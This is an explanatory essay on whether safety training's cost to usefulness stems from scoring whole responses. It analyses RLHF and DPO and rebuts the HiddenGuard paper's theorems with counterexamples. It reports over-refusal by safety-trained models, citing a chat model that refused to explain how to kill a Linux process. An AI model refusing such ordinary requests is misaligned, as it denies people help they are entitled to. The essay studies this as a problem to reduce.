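# Are safety-utility trade-offs inherent to global output-level optimisation of language models?

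## What a whole-response safety loss is and what counts as a trade-off

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developers first train it to predict a very large body of writing, then train it again to answer requests well, a stage called post-training. Part of post-training is safety training, which makes the model less likely to help with requests such as how to build a bomb. Safety training often makes models less useful in other ways, with some refusing harmless questions and some getting worse at mathematics or coding. Researchers disagree about why this happens and how much of it a better method could avoid.

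One explanation for the trade-off between safety and usefulness is that training scores whole responses. In *HiddenGuard*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2024) proposed a system that blacks out harmful words as a model writes them. They contrasted it with "global output-level optimization", and stated a theorem that such training must make the model less useful on at least some harmless prompts. A plainer name for what they criticise is a whole-response loss, which is a training loss that gives one score to a complete response. If this kind of loss is what makes models less useful, more careful work on data or rewards will not fix the problem, and developers will have to work on smaller units of text.

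### Tokens, losses and gradients

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given everything written so far, it assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. The software running it draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole sequence is then the product of the steps, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out. For a response $y$ of $T$ tokens to a prompt $x$:

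$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before the $t$-th, and $\theta$ for the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its probabilities. If the tokens of a three-token reply have probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the reply has a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum over tokens.

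A loss is a number that says how badly the model did on some example, and training consists of making it smaller. When a model learns to predict text, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the tokens that actually came next. A safety loss is higher the more harmful the response. The gradient of a loss lists, for every parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter grew a little. Each training step moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction:

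$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta)$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the length of the step. The model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a step on a question about explosives also shifts its answers about cooking, usually by very little. Two losses are in gradient conflict when their gradients have a negative dot product, in which case a small gradient step that lowers one loss raises the other.

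### How preference training scores a response

Much safety training uses human preferences, because people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write down a rule for good answers. The best-known recipe is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe it in three phases. Developers begin by fine-tuning the model on good example answers, which they call supervised fine-tuning. The model then writes pairs of answers, people mark the better one in each pair, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give any answer a number $r(x,y)$ that fits those choices. The usual assumption is that the chance of a person preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the gap between their rewards:

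$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns a gap of 0 into a probability of 50% and a gap of 2 into about 88%. In the last phase, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The second term is the KL penalty, which grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model. In safety training, the reference is the model as it was before that training. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight. If raters prefer a refusal over a bomb recipe, the reward acts as a safety loss with its sign reversed.

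Lambert stresses that RLHF treats the whole reply as a single action with a single reward, so a reply with nine useful sentences and one dangerous one gets one score. But not every part of RLHF is global. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that implementations usually apply the reward at the end of the reply and spread the KL penalty over the tokens. The penalty therefore reflects where in the reply the model has drifted from the reference model, but not which tokens do harm.

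Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues worked out the exact solution of the objective above and used it to turn the problem into a loss on pairs of complete answers, with $y_w$ the answer people preferred and $y_l$ the one they rejected. Let $h(y)$ be the log-probability that the model in training assigns to an answer $y$, minus the log-probability that the reference model assigns to it. The loss is then

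$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w) - h(y_l)]\big)\Big]$$

Each DPO step pushes the probability of the preferred answer up and that of the rejected answer down, and pushes harder on pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. Since the log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, the same weight multiplies the push on every token. If the rejected answer has nine sound sentences about household chemicals and a tenth on making a toxic gas, DPO pushes down the probability of all ten.

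The same whole-response loss can have quite different effects on the nine sound sentences, depending on the preferred answer. If the preferred answer opens with the same nine sentences and stops there, the upward and downward pushes on their probability cancel exactly, and the update comes only from the point where the answers diverge. If the preferred answer is a flat refusal, the two answers share nothing, so the pushes don't cancel.

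### Three places where a method can be local

"Global" and "local" can describe the loss, the parameters that training changes, or what happens while the model writes. A method can be local in one of these and global in another.

RLHF and DPO score the whole response, while token-level methods score individual tokens. Some methods fall between the two. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes outcome reward models, which give one score to everything the model wrote, from process reward models, which score each step of its reasoning. Supervised fine-tuning on refusals is hard to classify because its loss is summed over tokens, but every token comes from an answer that somebody chose as a whole.

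A developer can also keep a whole-response loss and restrict what it changes in the model. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*. They compute gradients on small sets of general tasks, such as reasoning and coding, and subtract from each safety gradient its component along the general-task gradients. The safety loss can be ordinary DPO.

The last place a safety method can act is generation. A filter that reads a finished answer and replaces it with a refusal doesn't change the model's parameters, and it is fully global because it accepts or rejects the whole answer. HiddenGuard also leaves the original parameters fixed, but it rates each token and redacts those it rates as harmful. Its training objective is mostly token-level, with an extra term for the coherence of the whole output.

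HiddenGuard differs from RLHF in its loss, the parameters it trains and how it treats text during generation. So if it keeps more of the model's usefulness than RLHF does, that result alone cannot show that the loss was responsible.

### Two costs under one name

A benign prompt is a request that a model can answer in full without causing harm. Over-refusal means refusing such a prompt, or hedging on it for no good reason. Lambert reprints a reply typical of early RLHF-trained chat models. When asked how to kill a Linux process, which means stopping a running program, the model declined to help "harm or destroy Linux processes or any other living being".

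Capability loss is a drop in skills such as mathematics or coding. Sun and colleagues give it a formula. With $\Phi$ as the score on a set of general tests,

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\mathrm{pre}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\mathrm{safe}})$$

A positive value means that the model scored better before safety training than after it.

Excessive refusal and lost capability need not occur together. A model may refuse the Linux question even though it could give the right command, while another may answer every question but get more of them wrong than it used to. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) gives some reason to expect this, reporting evidence in selected models that post-training can alter refusal more readily than underlying knowledge and reasoning. Yet the literature often gives both problems the same name. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*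 (2025), for example, uses "alignment tax" for both. *PolicyAlign* (2026) and *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) report safety, over-refusal and general performance separately. This is more useful because "utility", meaning how well a model serves people with legitimate requests, could otherwise refer to a refusal rate, a benchmark score or a user's rating.

The term "alignment tax" predates this use. Wiktionary traces it to a 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, were early to measure it in language models. They put fourteen sample conversations with a polite, helpful assistant before each test. With this prompt, their small models wrote worse Python code and their two largest wrote better code. They titled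 the discussion "Alignment Taxes/Bonuses". Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, avoid the term because, they argue, it conflates safety with alignment and suggests that a developer who pays the tax will get alignment.

### A cost compared with what?

Even when the two drawbacks are considered separately, "safety training reduces utility" can mean several things. The scores below are invented and run from 0 to 100, where higher is better. Safety is 100 minus the attack success rate, which is the percentage of harmful test requests that obtain a harmful response. Average utility is the mean of the two columns before it.

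| Model | Safety | Benign prompts that sound alarming | Mathematics and coding | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 40 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Model A | 80 | 50 | 70 | 60 |
| Model B | 80 | 74 | 90 | 82 |
| Model C | 95 | 60 | 80 | 70 |

Model B scores 6 points lower than the reference model on benign prompts that sound alarming, but 2 points higher on average. Safety training made B less useful on some prompts but more useful overall. The theorem in HiddenGuard is a claim about some prompts, so it could be true of a model that had improved on average.

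Models A and C both have lower average utility than the reference model, A by 20 points and C by 10. But A's loss was avoidable, since B reaches the same safety with a utility of 82. No model in the table has both C's safety of 95 and a utility above 70. Measured against the best attainable model at the same level of safety, A loses 22 points and C loses none. Sun and colleagues' formula compares a model with an earlier version of itself, so it cannot distinguish A's kind of loss from C's.

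The Pareto frontier is the set of models for which no available alternative improves safety or utility without worsening the other. Here it consists of B and C. Model A and the reference model lie inside it because B beats each of them on one measure and at least equals it on the other. Going from A to B moves towards the frontier and worsens neither measure. Going from B to C moves along the frontier, gaining 15 points of safety and losing 12 of utility, and only this second move is a trade-off in the strict sense. A researcher who compared only A with C would see safety and utility rise together and might conclude that there was no trade-off. Anwar and colleagues give a real example of movement towards the frontier. Constitutional AI, which uses AI feedback guided by written principles, improved on standard RLHF in both safety and performance.

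In practice, nobody has the full list of attainable models, and the frontier depends on the data, the model size and the allowed methods. Theorists can sometimes estimate a related limit. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) estimates the highest reward attainable at each KL distance from the starting model, and finds that about a thousand sampled responses per prompt are enough to trace the curve. But the curve plots reward against distance, and distance is at best a stand-in for lost utility, because a model can move far from its starting point and become more useful.

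A trade-off is inherent to whole-response losses only if the best combinations of safety and utility that developers can reach with them are worse than those they can reach by other means. If token-level methods run into the same limit, the trade-off still exists, but scoring whole responses is not its cause.

### Four explanations of the cost

A model's loss of utility has four proposed explanations, and more than one may well apply to the same model. Mei and colleagues argue that scoring whole responses teaches a model to be cautious in every context. Lambert attributes over-refusal mainly to the data and guidelines a developer chooses, which determine what training rewards, and considers it inaccurate to blame the training method. Sun and colleagues point to shared parameters, because a training step that improves safety can disturb directions that other skills rely on. The fourth explanation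 is that some requests are dual-use. Anwar and colleagues observe that a model good enough at biology to help a researcher might also help someone make a biological weapon. Where the correct answer would serve both people, any method that withholds it from one also withholds it from the other.

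## The theorem that whole-response optimisation must cost helpfulness

Mei and colleagues' first argument against scoring whole responses concerns refusals. A model trained to refuse either answers a question in full or declines it, and they argue that this makes it sometimes too cautious and sometimes too lax. It may withhold basic public information about a medicine because someone could misuse it, yet miss a harmful detail in an ordinary-looking answer. When an answer mixes harmless and harmful material, a refusal withholds both, whereas HiddenGuard's redaction is meant to keep the harmless part.

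They also worry that safety training that constrains a model too much may make its internal representations of different inputs nearly identical, which they call representation collapse. But their formal definition covers only adversarial inputs, meaning prompts that seek harmful content. A model could represent every request for a bomb recipe in the same way and still distinguish a question about bread from one about cake. So the claim that people with benign prompts must lose something rests on the theorem.

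HiddenGuard appeared in the proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026. The theorems and proofs discussed below come from the 2024 preprint.

### What the theorem states and assumes

According to Theorem 1, a model optimised to minimise a safety loss on its outputs has a higher utility loss than the original model on at least one benign prompt, meaning that its response to that prompt is less useful.

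An appendix lists eight assumptions for the paper's theory as a whole. Three of them concern HiddenGuard's own components, some idealised functions and the smoothness of activation functions, and Theorem 1 doesn't need them. The other five are:

- training samples come independently from a fixed distribution;
- the model has enough capacity to approximate the desired functions;
- the losses are convex and differentiable in their arguments;
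- the weight on safety, $\lambda$, is a positive constant;
- training converges to a minimum, possibly only a local one.

A convex function is bowl-shaped, so it has no dips apart from its lowest point. But these losses are defined on the model's outputs, and a loss can be convex in the outputs without being convex in the parameters, which training adjusts. The proof still holds because it requires only that the gradient be zero where training stops.

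The capacity assumption is more of a problem because it works against the theorem. If the desired function answers every benign prompt and refuses every harmful one, there is little reason to expect a model that can approximate it to lose helpfulness. Mei and colleagues also assume that safety and usefulness conflict, but they introduce this assumption in the middle of the proof instead of including it among the eight.

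### The proof, step by step

Let $B_\theta(x)$ be the loss of a model with parameters $\theta$ on a benign prompt $x$, and $S_\theta(x)$ its safety loss. The proof opens with parameters $\theta^*$ that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{benign}}\big[B_\theta(x)\big] + \lambda \, \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim \text{harmful}}\big[S_\theta(x')\big]$$

This objective differs from the theorem's, which contained only a safety loss. A safety loss does not reward a good answer about cooking, so a model that refused everything could score perfectly on it. The combined objective penalises refusing the cooking question. It is closer to real training (in RLHF, for instance, the KL penalty keeps the model near its reference), but a proof about it cannot establish a claim about minimising the safety loss alone.

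Mei and colleagues then assume that for some benign prompt $x_b$ the two gradients conflict:

$$\nabla B_\theta(x_b) \cdot \nabla S_\theta(x_b) < 0$$

They give no argument for this. They also evaluate $S$ on a benign prompt here, although the objective applies it only to harmful ones. Unless $x_b$ is also among the harmful prompts, $\nabla S_\theta(x_b)$ plays no part in training.

The next line is correct. At a minimum, the gradient of the whole objective is zero. From this they conclude that the gradients must also cancel at the single prompt $x_b$:

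$$\nabla B_{\theta^*}(x_b) + \lambda \nabla S_{\theta^*}(x_b) = 0$$

That doesn't follow, because a sum can be zero without each of its parts being zero. Take a model with one parameter, two benign prompts and one harmful prompt, and let $\lambda = 1$. At the optimum, the benign losses might have slopes of 4 and −2, which average to 1, and the safety loss a slope of −1. The total is zero because the other two slopes offset the first prompt's slope of 4. If the developer dropped the safety loss and trained again, the two benign slopes might settle at 3 and −3, and the first prompt's loss would still be above its minimum. A model that uses the same parameters for every prompt will often serve some prompts less well than it could, even without safety training.

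Taking the dot product of the last equation with $\nabla B_{\theta^*}(x_b)$ and rearranging gives

$$-\lambda \, \nabla S_{\theta^*}(x_b) \cdot \nabla B_{\theta^*}(x_b) = \big\| \nabla B_{\theta^*}(x_b) \big\|^2 > 0$$

The algebra is valid as long as the gradient isn't zero, but its only conclusion is that the dot product is negative, which Mei and colleagues had already assumed.

They then go straight to the conclusion:

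$$B_{\theta^*}(x_b) > B_{\theta}(x_b)$$

Here $\theta$ is the original model, whose loss does not appear in any earlier line of the proof. A gradient at $\theta^*$ describes how the loss would change if the parameters moved slightly from $\theta^*$. It does not show whether the model is better or worse there than at $\theta$, which may be far away. Sun and colleagues define the alignment tax as a comparison with the original model, and the proof contains no such comparison.

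### A counterexample with two parameters

A gap in a proof doesn't make the theorem false, since a better proof might exist. But a model with just two parameters, $a$ and $b$, is enough to show that the conclusion can fail when everything the proof relies on is true. Let its losses on a single prompt be

$$B = a^2 + b^2, \qquad S = (a-1)^2 + b^2$$

We can think of $a$ as how readily the model refuses and $b$ as how badly it misreads requests. The benign loss is lowest when $a$ is 0, and the safety loss is lowest when $a$ is 1. Both are lowest when $b$ is 0. Suppose $\lambda = 1$ and the original model is at $(a, b) = (0.5, 0.3)$.

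At the start, the gradient of $B$ is $(1, 0.6)$ and the gradient of $S$ is $(-1, 0.6)$. They conflict because their dot product, −1 + 0.36 = −0.64, is negative. The sum of the losses is smallest at $(0.5, 0)$, where the gradients are $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$. These also conflict, and they sum to zero, as the proof requires.

| Point $(a, b)$ | Benign loss | Safety loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original model (0.5, 0.3) | 0.34 | 0.34 |
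| Minimum of the sum (0.5, 0) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Minimum of the benign loss (0, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| Minimum of the safety loss (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |

Both losses fall from 0.34 to 0.25, and they fall together at every small step. The two losses' gradients in $a$ cancel, which leaves a combined gradient of $(0, 1.2)$ at the start, so training only reduces the misreading, $b$. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step takes $b$ from 0.3 to 0.18 and both losses to about 0.28. The conclusion fails even though the losses are convex and differentiable and the example has only one prompt, which makes the otherwise faulty step from the average to a single prompt valid here.

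The theorem's conclusion would hold with a different starting point. From $(0.2, 0.1)$, the same training reaches the same optimum, but the benign loss rises from 0.05 to 0.25 while the safety loss falls from 0.65 to 0.25. The gradients at $\theta^*$ are identical in both cases, so an argument based only on the optimum could not distinguish them.

If training minimised the safety loss alone, as in the theorem's wording, the model would end at $(1, 0)$ and its benign loss would rise from 0.34 to 1. But if the model began at $(2, 0)$, its benign loss would fall from 4 to 1, so the theorem as stated isn't true in general either.

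Although a real language model has billions of parameters and answers more than one prompt, the proof uses nothing specific to language models. It would have to work for any differentiable losses with conflicting gradients, including these, which are about the simplest there are.

### What gradient conflict can predict

One could still defend the idea behind the theorem, because gradient conflict is real. *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (2026) locates conflicts between safety and utility in certain attention heads, the components through which a model relates each token to earlier ones. But *PiKE* (2025) reports that conflicts between tasks are rare in large-scale language model training, where the gradients of different tasks mostly agree or are close to perpendicular. *PiKE* studies how to mix training data for many tasks, so its finding may not apply to safety training. The proof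 also requires only one benign prompt with a conflict, which is probably not hard to find among millions.

The trouble is how little follows from finding one. *Recon* (2023), a paper on training one network for several tasks, gives the standard formula. If a step of size $\alpha$ follows the gradient $g_i$ of one task, the loss on another task with gradient $g_j$ changes by

$$\Delta \mathcal{L}_j = -\alpha \, g_i \cdot g_j + o(\alpha)$$

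where $o(\alpha)$ is a remainder that shrinks faster than $\alpha$ does. In the two-parameter example, a step of 0.1 on the safety loss alone should therefore raise the benign loss by about 0.064. The actual rise is 0.078, and the estimate gets better as the step gets smaller. So conflict correctly predicts that a small step on safety alone will hurt. It doesn't predict the effect of a step on both losses, which in the example helps both, and it certainly doesn't predict the result of thousands of steps.

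*Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), which made gradient conflict a popular diagnosis, states that conflicting gradients "are not detrimental on their own", since following the average gradient should still reduce the combined loss. According to the paper, conflict can be expected to do damage when one task's gradient is also much larger than the other's, so that it dominates the average, and the combined loss curves sharply upwards along the step. The optimiser then overestimates how much the dominant task will gain and underestimates how much the other will lose. These conditions make it harder to reach a good solution with finite steps, but they don't imply that the solution itself must be worse than the starting point.

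Conflict between the gradients at the optimum is even less informative. When training stops at a minimum of the sum of two average losses, their gradients must either both be zero or point in exactly opposite directions. Opposed gradients there show only that training on either loss alone would move the parameters away from that point.

Experiments outside safety training also show that conflict between gradients is a poor predictor of harm to performance. *ForkMerge* (2023) trained partly trained models for one more step on two tasks at once and compared the gain or loss in performance with the angle between the tasks' gradients. Performance was only weakly related to the angle, and the harm was sometimes worse when the gradients pointed in nearly the same direction. *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) counted conflicting pairs of gradients in each pass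 through the data and found that the count did not correlate well with performance.

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) comes closer to the present question, but it examines the reverse effect, in which fine-tuning on harmless data reduces a model's safety. Fine-tuning on the 100 examples with the least gradient conflict did less damage than fine-tuning on 100 random ones, but the attack success rate still exceeded 52% in every condition. Gradient conflict therefore made the damage worse, but much of the damage occurred even when there was little conflict. If the same is true when safety training reduces usefulness, a theorem that starts from gradient conflict would miss much of the loss, even if its proof were sound.

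### A loss on some prompt

The conclusion would also be weaker than it sounds, because almost any change to a model makes at least one response worse. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) looked at ordinary upgrades between versions of open models, such as Qwen2.5 to Qwen3. Newer versions typically score higher overall, but each upgrade also produced "negative flips", questions that the old version answered correctly and the new one got wrong.

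In one example, a teacher has 33 classes a week, each with 15 students who pay $15 apiece. The old model correctly calculated the weekly total as $7,425, but the new one answered $2,925. Across five upgrades, the old models solved 43 to 125 problems in the subset of the coding benchmark HumanEval that the researchers used, and each new model failed 10 to 17 of the problems its predecessor had solved. On a second coding benchmark, MBPP, the old models solved 121 to 296 problems, and the new ones failed 17 to 40 of those.

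These flips don't show that upgrading a model inherently reduces its coding ability, and for the same reason, one worse answer after safety training wouldn't show a trade-off between safety and utility. A trade-off would mean that answers get worse on average, or at least across some group of prompts that people care about, such as medical questions that sound alarming.

### What can be repaired

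A statement similar to Theorem 1 is true. Let $\bar B$ and $\bar S$ be the average benign and safety losses, and let $B_{\min}$ and $S_{\min}$ be the lowest value of each that any available model reaches.

**Repaired theorem.** If no available model reaches both $B_{\min}$ and $S_{\min}$, then every available model has $\bar B > B_{\min}$ or $\bar S > S_{\min}$.

The proof takes one step. The premise rules out a model that reaches both minima, so every model must exceed the minimum on at least one loss. In the two-parameter example, $B_{\min}$ and $S_{\min}$ are both 0 but occur at different points. The optimum at $(0.5, 0)$ exceeds each minimum by 0.25.

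If a model minimises $\bar B + \lambda \bar S$, any other model whose benign loss is lower by $d$ must have a safety loss that is higher by at least $d/\lambda$, because otherwise its total would be below the minimum. The optimised model is therefore on the Pareto frontier, and any further gain in usefulness must reduce safety. For example, moving from $(0.5, 0)$ to $(0.4, 0)$ cuts the benign loss by 0.09 and raises the safety loss by 0.11.

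Mei and colleagues concluded that the optimised model does worse than the original on at least one benign prompt. This follows if we add two conditions: the original model had the lowest possible average benign loss, and the optimised model does not. The average benign loss must then have risen, so the loss on at least one benign prompt must have risen too.

The first condition is demanding, however. Developers stop training long before a model is as useful as it could be, and the two-parameter model improved on both losses because it started with room to improve. The condition might roughly hold for a model already tuned for helpfulness until it stopped improving. Even then, it would concern the loss on the training objective, which can rise slightly without people finding the model less useful.

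The theorem also assumes that no model minimises both losses. Whether this is true depends on the prompts, the losses and what the model can represent, not on whether a loss gives one score per response.

### The same argument against token-level methods

The proof of Theorem 1 does not use the fact that the safety loss scores a whole response. It treats $S$ as a differentiable function of the parameters, which also describes a loss that sums scores for individual tokens. If the argument were valid, it would apply equally to HiddenGuard.

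In HiddenGuard, a small network called the router rates how harmful each token is. Its training loss penalises low ratings for harmful tokens and high ratings for harmless ones, and the same parameters determine both. If these two penalties replace $S$ and $B$, the steps of the proof imply that training must make the router worse on some harmless token than it was before. It would be strange if this had to be true, since an untrained router gives arbitrary ratings. The repaired theorem applies to the router and is quite believable there. If no setting of the router's parameters catches every harmful token and passes every harmless one, some errors will remain.

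Any training loss that sums token scores is also a whole-response loss. In the earlier answer, with nine sound sentences about household chemicals and a tenth on making a toxic gas, a token-level grader could give 1 to each of, say, twelve tokens in the tenth sentence and 0 to every other token. The sum is 12, and a developer could use that total as the score for the whole response. The two losses agree on every possible response, so they have the same minimum, and the best model under the token-level loss is also the best under a whole-response loss.

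Token scores change how much the model learns from each example. If it gets only the total, training has to compare many responses to find out which tokens caused the 12. Token scores provide that information directly, so they may well get the model closer to the optimum with the same data and computing power. This would be a good practical reason to use them, but a difference in efficiency would not show that the trade-off is inherent, because that depends on what is attainable. The argument also doesn't cover methods such as HiddenGuard, which leave the model unchanged and edit its text as it writes.

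Two further theorems in the preprint compare HiddenGuard with the alternatives and might still show that it can do something no whole-response loss can.

### Theorem 2 assumes that redaction spares everything harmless

Theorem 2 is about mutual information, which measures in bits how much one learns about one thing by seeing another. It states that HiddenGuard's output carries at least as much information about the benign tokens in the input as the output of a globally optimised model does, give or take a negligible amount $\epsilon$:

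$$I(S_{\text{benign}}; O_{\text{HiddenGuard}}) \ge I(S_{\text{benign}}; O_{\text{global}}) - \epsilon$$

In this formula, $S_{\text{benign}}$ stands for the benign tokens and $O$ for an output. Mei and colleagues assume "selective redaction", meaning that HiddenGuard changes only harmful tokens and that the benign ones are identical in both outputs. But then the globally optimised model hasn't lost any benign tokens either. Both outputs carry all the information about those tokens, so the two sides of the comparison are equal. The assumption therefore rules out the damage that Theorem 1 attributes to global optimisation.

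The proof also relies on the data processing inequality, a standard result that processing a message can't add information about its source. The proof treats HiddenGuard's output as the result of processing the global method's output. HiddenGuard's output would then contain at most as much information as the global method's, which is the reverse of what the proof is meant to show. The inequality doesn't fit the system anyway, because HiddenGuard processes the original model's text, not the output of a globally optimised model.

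Selective redaction is also a strong assumption about real filters. Elsewhere in the appendix, Mei and colleagues allow the router to flag a harmless token with some small probability. If that probability were 1%, a harmless 1,000-token answer would lose about ten tokens. In their tests on three models, the router's precision was 0.85 to 0.93 under the stricter criterion, so some of what it flagged was harmless.

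Language models that redact documents make far more mistakes than that. *RedacBench* (2026) tested eleven of them on removing sensitive statements while leaving everything else in place. One of the more aggressive methods removed 80.9% of the sensitive statements but kept only 37.6% of the other information. Across all the models and methods, more security came with less utility. Redacting documents differs from blocking dangerous instructions, and a router with access to a model's internal states may do better. Still, these methods edit text selectively and face a trade-off between security and utility.

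Even perfect selective redaction would not guarantee a useful answer, because mutual information counts surviving tokens regardless of whether they are useful. For example, a filter that deletes the names of both chemicals from "never mix bleach with ammonia" keeps every benign word but loses the warning.

### Theorem 3 assumes a perfect classifier

Theorem 3 is a stronger claim, that HiddenGuard reaches "the optimal point on the Pareto frontier" if the moderation function classifies harmful tokens perfectly. The appendix states this without proof. A frontier usually contains many points, and calling one of them optimal requires deciding how much utility to give up for safety. The claim that HiddenGuard lies somewhere on the frontier is well defined, but it doesn't follow from perfect classification.

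Knowing which token is harmful doesn't determine how to handle it. *C-sanitized* (2014), a paper on protecting privacy in documents, recommends replacing a risky term with a more general one, such as "AIDS" with "disease". The general term reveals less but keeps part of the meaning, while redacting the word removes its meaning and alerts readers that there was something to hide. Whenever the general term is harmless enough, replacing is as safe as redacting and more useful. HiddenGuard's abstract mentions both replacing and redacting information, but the procedure in the preprint outputs only a redaction mark.

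Harm can also lie in a combination of tokens. For example, instructions might be dangerous only if the reader learns the names of two ingredients, each of them ordinary by itself. Removing either name makes the text safe. If a classifier marks both as harmful, HiddenGuard removes both, though removing only one would be equally safe and a bit more useful. If it marks just one, somebody has to choose which, and the label no longer depends on the token alone. Mei and colleagues seem aware of the issue, since their notation includes an ideal classifier that evaluates sets of tokens, but Theorem 3 assumes only that harmful tokens are classified perfectly.

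The comparison with whole-response methods is also uneven, because only HiddenGuard gets a perfect classifier. With a perfect judge of complete answers, a whole-response method would never have a reason to refuse a benign prompt. It could also match redaction on answers that mix harmless and harmful material, where redaction seems most likely to have an advantage. HiddenGuard's redacted output is itself a complete response, so a whole-response loss could give it the best score, and under the preprint's own assumption about capacity, a model could learn to write it directly.

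## When a whole-response optimum costs nothing

For training with a KL penalty, the exact solution behind DPO gives the probability of every response under the best possible model. It shows when whole-response training leaves the model's behaviour on benign prompts unchanged, and how much worse the results are when the judge of complete answers is imperfect.

### The best model for a single prompt

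Let $L(x,y)$ be the safety loss of a complete response $y$ to a prompt $x$. For each prompt, training with a KL penalty minimises the average loss plus $\beta$ times the distance from the reference model:

$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, L(x,y) + \beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Both terms fit under one logarithm:

$$\beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{-L(x,y)/\beta}}$$

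The numbers in the denominator don't generally add up to 1 over all responses. Dividing each by their sum, $Z(x)$, turns them into probabilities:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{-L(x,y)/\beta}$$

The objective is now $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \beta \log Z(x)$. Training can't affect the second term, because $Z(x)$ depends only on the reference model and the loss. The first term is zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum.

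The optimal model's probability for each response is the old probability multiplied by a factor that shrinks as the loss grows, then rescaled so that the total is 1. This calculation is separate for each prompt, so the losses on requests for bomb recipes don't affect the probabilities of responses to a question about bread.

If every response to the bread question has the same loss, their probabilities are all multiplied by the same factor, which the rescaling cancels. The model then answers exactly as it did before training. The shared loss needn't be zero, since Rafailov and colleagues proved that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt leaves the optimum unchanged. A judge that rates every answer about household chemicals as slightly risky therefore doesn't change the model's answers, as long as it rates a refusal as equally risky.

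The derivation assumes that the model can assign any probabilities to the possible responses to each prompt. Real models share parameters between prompts, so the formula can fail for them.

### What scoring mistakes cost

Suppose the reference model answers a benign prompt with probability 0.9 and refuses it with probability 0.1. If both responses have a loss of 0, the optimum leaves these probabilities unchanged. If the judge mistakenly gives the answer a loss of 1, and $\beta$ is 0.5, the answer's weight falls to $0.9 \times e^{-2} \approx 0.122$ while the refusal's weight stays at 0.1. The answer's new probability is then 0.122 / 0.222, or about 0.55, so the refusal rate rises from 10% to about 45%.

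A smaller $\beta$ increases the effect of scoring errors. A developer might lower it to 0.15 so that a harmful answer, also starting at 0.9, drops to about 1%. At that setting, a benign answer with a mistaken loss of only 0.2 falls from 90% to 70%. The error in the scores causes this drop, and with correct scores the same $\beta$ would leave the benign answer at 90%. Because the drop appears when the developer lowers $\beta$ for safety, it could easily look like a trade-off between safety and usefulness.

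The formula also applies to answers that mix harmless and harmful material, which Mei and colleagues consider the hardest case for whole-response training. One example is the answer with nine sound sentences about household chemicals and a tenth on making a toxic gas. Suppose $\beta$ is again 0.5 and the judge gives a loss of 1 to the full answer and 0 to every other response.

| Response | Old probability | Loss | Weight | New probability |
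|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten sentences | 0.60 | 1 | 0.081 | 0.17 |
| The nine sound sentences | 0.30 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.62 |
| A refusal | 0.10 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.21 |

The nine-sentence answer gains the most probability. It was three times as likely as a refusal before training and still is afterwards, because equally good responses keep their ratio at the optimum, as Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) point out in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*. Refusals become more common only because the probability lost by the dangerous answer must go to other responses. If the reference model had hardly ever stopped after nine sentences, most of that probability would have gone to refusals. So whether this kind of training produces flat refusals depends a lot on what the model was already likely to write.

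### Training without a KL penalty

If a developer minimises only the safety loss, a model that refuses everything is optimal, but so is one that answers every benign prompt in full and refuses every harmful one. Minimising this loss can therefore lead to the drop in helpfulness that HiddenGuard's theorem describes, but it doesn't have to.

Which of these models a developer ends up with depends on how training proceeds. If all responses to a benign prompt have the same loss, the average loss on that prompt is the same for every model. Its gradient is therefore zero, so training on that prompt doesn't change the model.

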